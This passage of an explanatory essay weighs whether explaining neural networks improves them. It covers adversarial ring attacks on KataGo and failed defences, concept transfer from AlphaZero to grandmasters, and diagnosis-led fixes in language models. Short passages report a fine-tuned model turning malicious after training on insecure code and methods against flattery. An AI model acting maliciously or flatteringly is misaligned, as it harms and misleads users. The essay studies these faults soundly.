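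Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and tried two others. In one, KataGo and an opponent took turns learning to beat each other for nine rounds. In the other, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly, to see whether convolutions caused the weakness. They then trained new opponents against each finished program.

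| Program under attack | Simulations per move | Opponent's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo with ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo with ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo with ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

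The defences made attacks harder. One opponent trained with little compute won 81% of games against the nine-round version at 512 simulations but only 4% at 4,096. Nearly all the successful attacks still used a ring, with small changes to its size or to the stones inside it. A person who knows the trick hardly notices these changes, and Tseng and colleagues point out that it is easy to tell a beginner how to defend against it.

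They also found a different fault, which let an opponent beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games at 512 simulations by getting it to give away two stones. KataGo played as if it could capture a stone in return, but that capture would have repeated an earlier position of the whole board, which Go forbids. Wu found that changing this rule made no difference to the network's predictions. His best guess, in the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, was that the network had not learned when the rule matters because it so rarely does.

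The vision transformer's losses are evidence against one part of Wu's first explanation, that convolutions were to blame. He later kept the other part, that rings are too rare in self-play for the network to learn them well, and added that what it learns from ordinary fights doesn't carry over to rings. An explanation can therefore be plausible enough to guide a repair and still be wrong about which part of the system is at fault.

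More training was not enough in any of these tests, but none directly compared training with and without a diagnosis. KataGo's developers had a rough diagnosis and chose practice positions to match. The nine-round defence relied on whatever attacks the opponent found, and it also failed. Nobody has a full explanation, so a repair based on one is untested. Tseng and colleagues think training against a large enough variety of attacks might still work, although finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. The Go results may also not apply to other systems, since *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that language models trained against an attacker that kept learning resisted manipulation increasingly well, even in tests kept out of training.

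### Go programs in 2026

Nobody appears to have published a similar attack on KataGo's newest networks, which use transformers. *Transformers are here*, an announcement by AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, says these networks make fewer mistakes in complicated fights. That is evidence of greater strength, but Tseng and colleagues' transformer was strong too. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a network combining convolutions with a transformer, which reduced the chance of a successful ring attack from 70% to 24%. However, the test used 24 existing games, and KataGo had also resisted old attacks until someone trained a new opponent.

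In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1, according to 권's Korean newspaper report, *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다* (2026). He started with a two-stone advantage, worth about 17 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move. In the second game he chose a long opening sequence that filled much of the board, then tried to protect his lead, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). The match is therefore some evidence of KataGo's ordinary strength under a time limit, but little evidence of whether the ring trick still works.

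### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for chess ideas inside AlphaZero that people did not already know. AlphaZero turns each position into a long list of numbers, and the researchers represented a concept as another list, v, of the same length. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the position shows the concept.

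To find concepts, they started with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. AlphaZero's search gives a preferred line of play and several worse ones. The researchers looked for the simplest v (the one with the smallest total size of its entries) that satisfied

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step

z⁺ is AlphaZero's list for a position in the preferred line, and z⁻ is its list for the position at the same depth in a worse line. The concept is then something the preferred line has more of. The researchers reversed the sign to find what AlphaZero avoids.

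Many of the results were familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so the researchers used two filters:

- **Whether the concept can be taught.** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final one in under 20% of the concept's positions. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.
- **Whether it is new.** They tried to rebuild each v from patterns in AlphaZero's own games and from patterns in grandmasters' games. They kept it only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the closer match, which removed 27.1% of the rest.

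Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on the remaining concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. They received no names or descriptions for the concepts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
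| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they improved from 25% to 47%. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop forward to provoke a pawn move, then retreats the bishop to the square where the grandmaster would have put it immediately. The pawn move weakens the enemy king just enough for AlphaZero to give up its queen later for two lesser pieces.

The study was small and had no comparison group that studied other strong AlphaZero moves. The grandmasters may therefore have learned partly to expect strange moves, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge, though players at this level look for such moves anyway. A "correct" answer means only that the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move.

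AlphaZero itself did not improve, because its weights stayed the same. But the first filter gives some support to the claim that explanation reduces the training needed for improvement. Earlier versions of AlphaZero learned much faster from positions that illustrated a concept than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes over a small set of positions illustrating a concept, they did as well on unseen examples of it as they would have after 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play. However, they were copying a stronger version of the same program, so this method would not have helped the strongest version.

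### Repairs and designs based on a diagnosis

Diagnosing a fault has sometimes led to a better architecture. An early example is the language-model architecture H3, introduced in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022). Its designers were working on state-space models, which carry a summary of the text forward instead of looking back at every earlier word as a transformer does. These models predicted text less well than transformers. According to *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), the designers found that the models failed at recalling tokens from earlier in a sequence and at comparing tokens with each other. They added one layer that keeps a short window of recent tokens and another that carries information across the whole text, and multiplied the layers' outputs. This closed most of the gap with transformers, but a more flexible design replaced H3 a year later.

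H3's designers found these failures with small artificial tests, not by examining weights. But one of the tests came from earlier research on how transformers work internally, so inspection helped indirectly.

In a more recent example, Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues noticed in 2023 that language models direct a lot of attention to the first few tokens of a text, even when those tokens mean nothing. An attention head has to divide a fixed total of attention among the tokens, so the attention has to go somewhere even when nothing in the text is relevant. This explained why models broke down on very long texts once the first tokens dropped out of memory. Keeping the first four tokens in memory solved the problem without retraining. OpenAI's gpt-oss models of 2025 have a built-in way for each head to attend to nothing.

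Alibaba's Qwen team reached a similar result in 2025, mostly by trial and error. They compared about 30 ways of adding gates to a transformer's attention layers. The best one improved performance, and their analysis showed that it also largely removed the model's tendency to attend to the first token.

Researchers have also tried to repair undesirable behaviour this way. In 2025 OpenAI researchers studied why a model trained on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, may start giving malicious answers about unrelated subjects. They found a feature in GPT-4o associated with villainous characters. Strengthening it made the model's answers worse, and suppressing it made them better. But training on a few hundred harmless examples also repaired the model, and researchers could have tried that without knowing about the feature.

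A similar comparison is possible for methods of preventing unwanted traits. Runjin Chen and colleagues identified patterns of internal activity that correspond to traits such as flattery. Adding such a pattern during training on flawed data made the model less likely to acquire the trait, apparently because training no longer had to change the weights to produce it. Later in 2025, Daniel Tan and colleagues got a similar effect by including a sentence during training that told the model to show the unwanted trait, then leaving it out afterwards. The two teams used different tests, so it is unclear which method works better, but the second doesn't require access to the network's internals.

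Direct comparisons in the same year mostly favoured simpler methods. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues at Stanford tested ways of making a language model's answers reflect a chosen concept. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than every method that changed the model's internal activity. A Google DeepMind team tried to recognise harmful requests using features that a separate network had extracted from a model's activity, but a simple classifier trained directly on that activity did better. The classifier still used the model's internals, but it did not require anyone to interpret them.

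### Average and dependable performance

Most tests of AI systems measure average performance, in which each situation counts according to how often it comes up:

average score = sum over all situations of (frequency × score)

Dependable performance is closer to a system's lowest score in any situation that an opponent or accident might create, which can be far below its average score. If rings mattered in 0.1% of ordinary games and KataGo lost all of them, its overall win rate would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points. Self-play does little to correct such a rare fault, and a tournament would probably not reveal it. But an opponent who knows how to create a ring can use the fault to win almost every game.

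On the evidence so far, explanation plays only a small role in raising average performance. H3 and the attention research show that a diagnosis can help designers decide what to change, but other researchers have made comparable gains by trying many changes and measuring the results. Nobody has shown that a large network's average performance stops improving because the network is unexplained.

Explanation is more closely connected to dependable performance, but it did not expose the fault in KataGo. Wang and colleagues found the ring trick by training an opponent, after people had used the program for about three years without reporting it. Wu's partial explanation then helped the developers choose practice positions, which stopped the existing attack but not new versions of it.

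Some evidence also suggests that networks are hard to interpret and easy to fool for the same reason. A network can store more features than it has units by letting features share units, which makes it harder to tell what any unit does. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports that very small networks became easier to fool as more features shared units, and that training them to resist being fooled reduced the sharing. Large networks may not behave the same way.

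Trial and error is least useful for ruling out undiscovered faults. Each new version of KataGo resisted the old attacks, and each time researchers trained an opponent that could beat it. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, so nobody can test them all. Someone would probably need to know how the network judges positions in general to be confident that no serious fault remains, and no one has yet explained a strong Go network that well.
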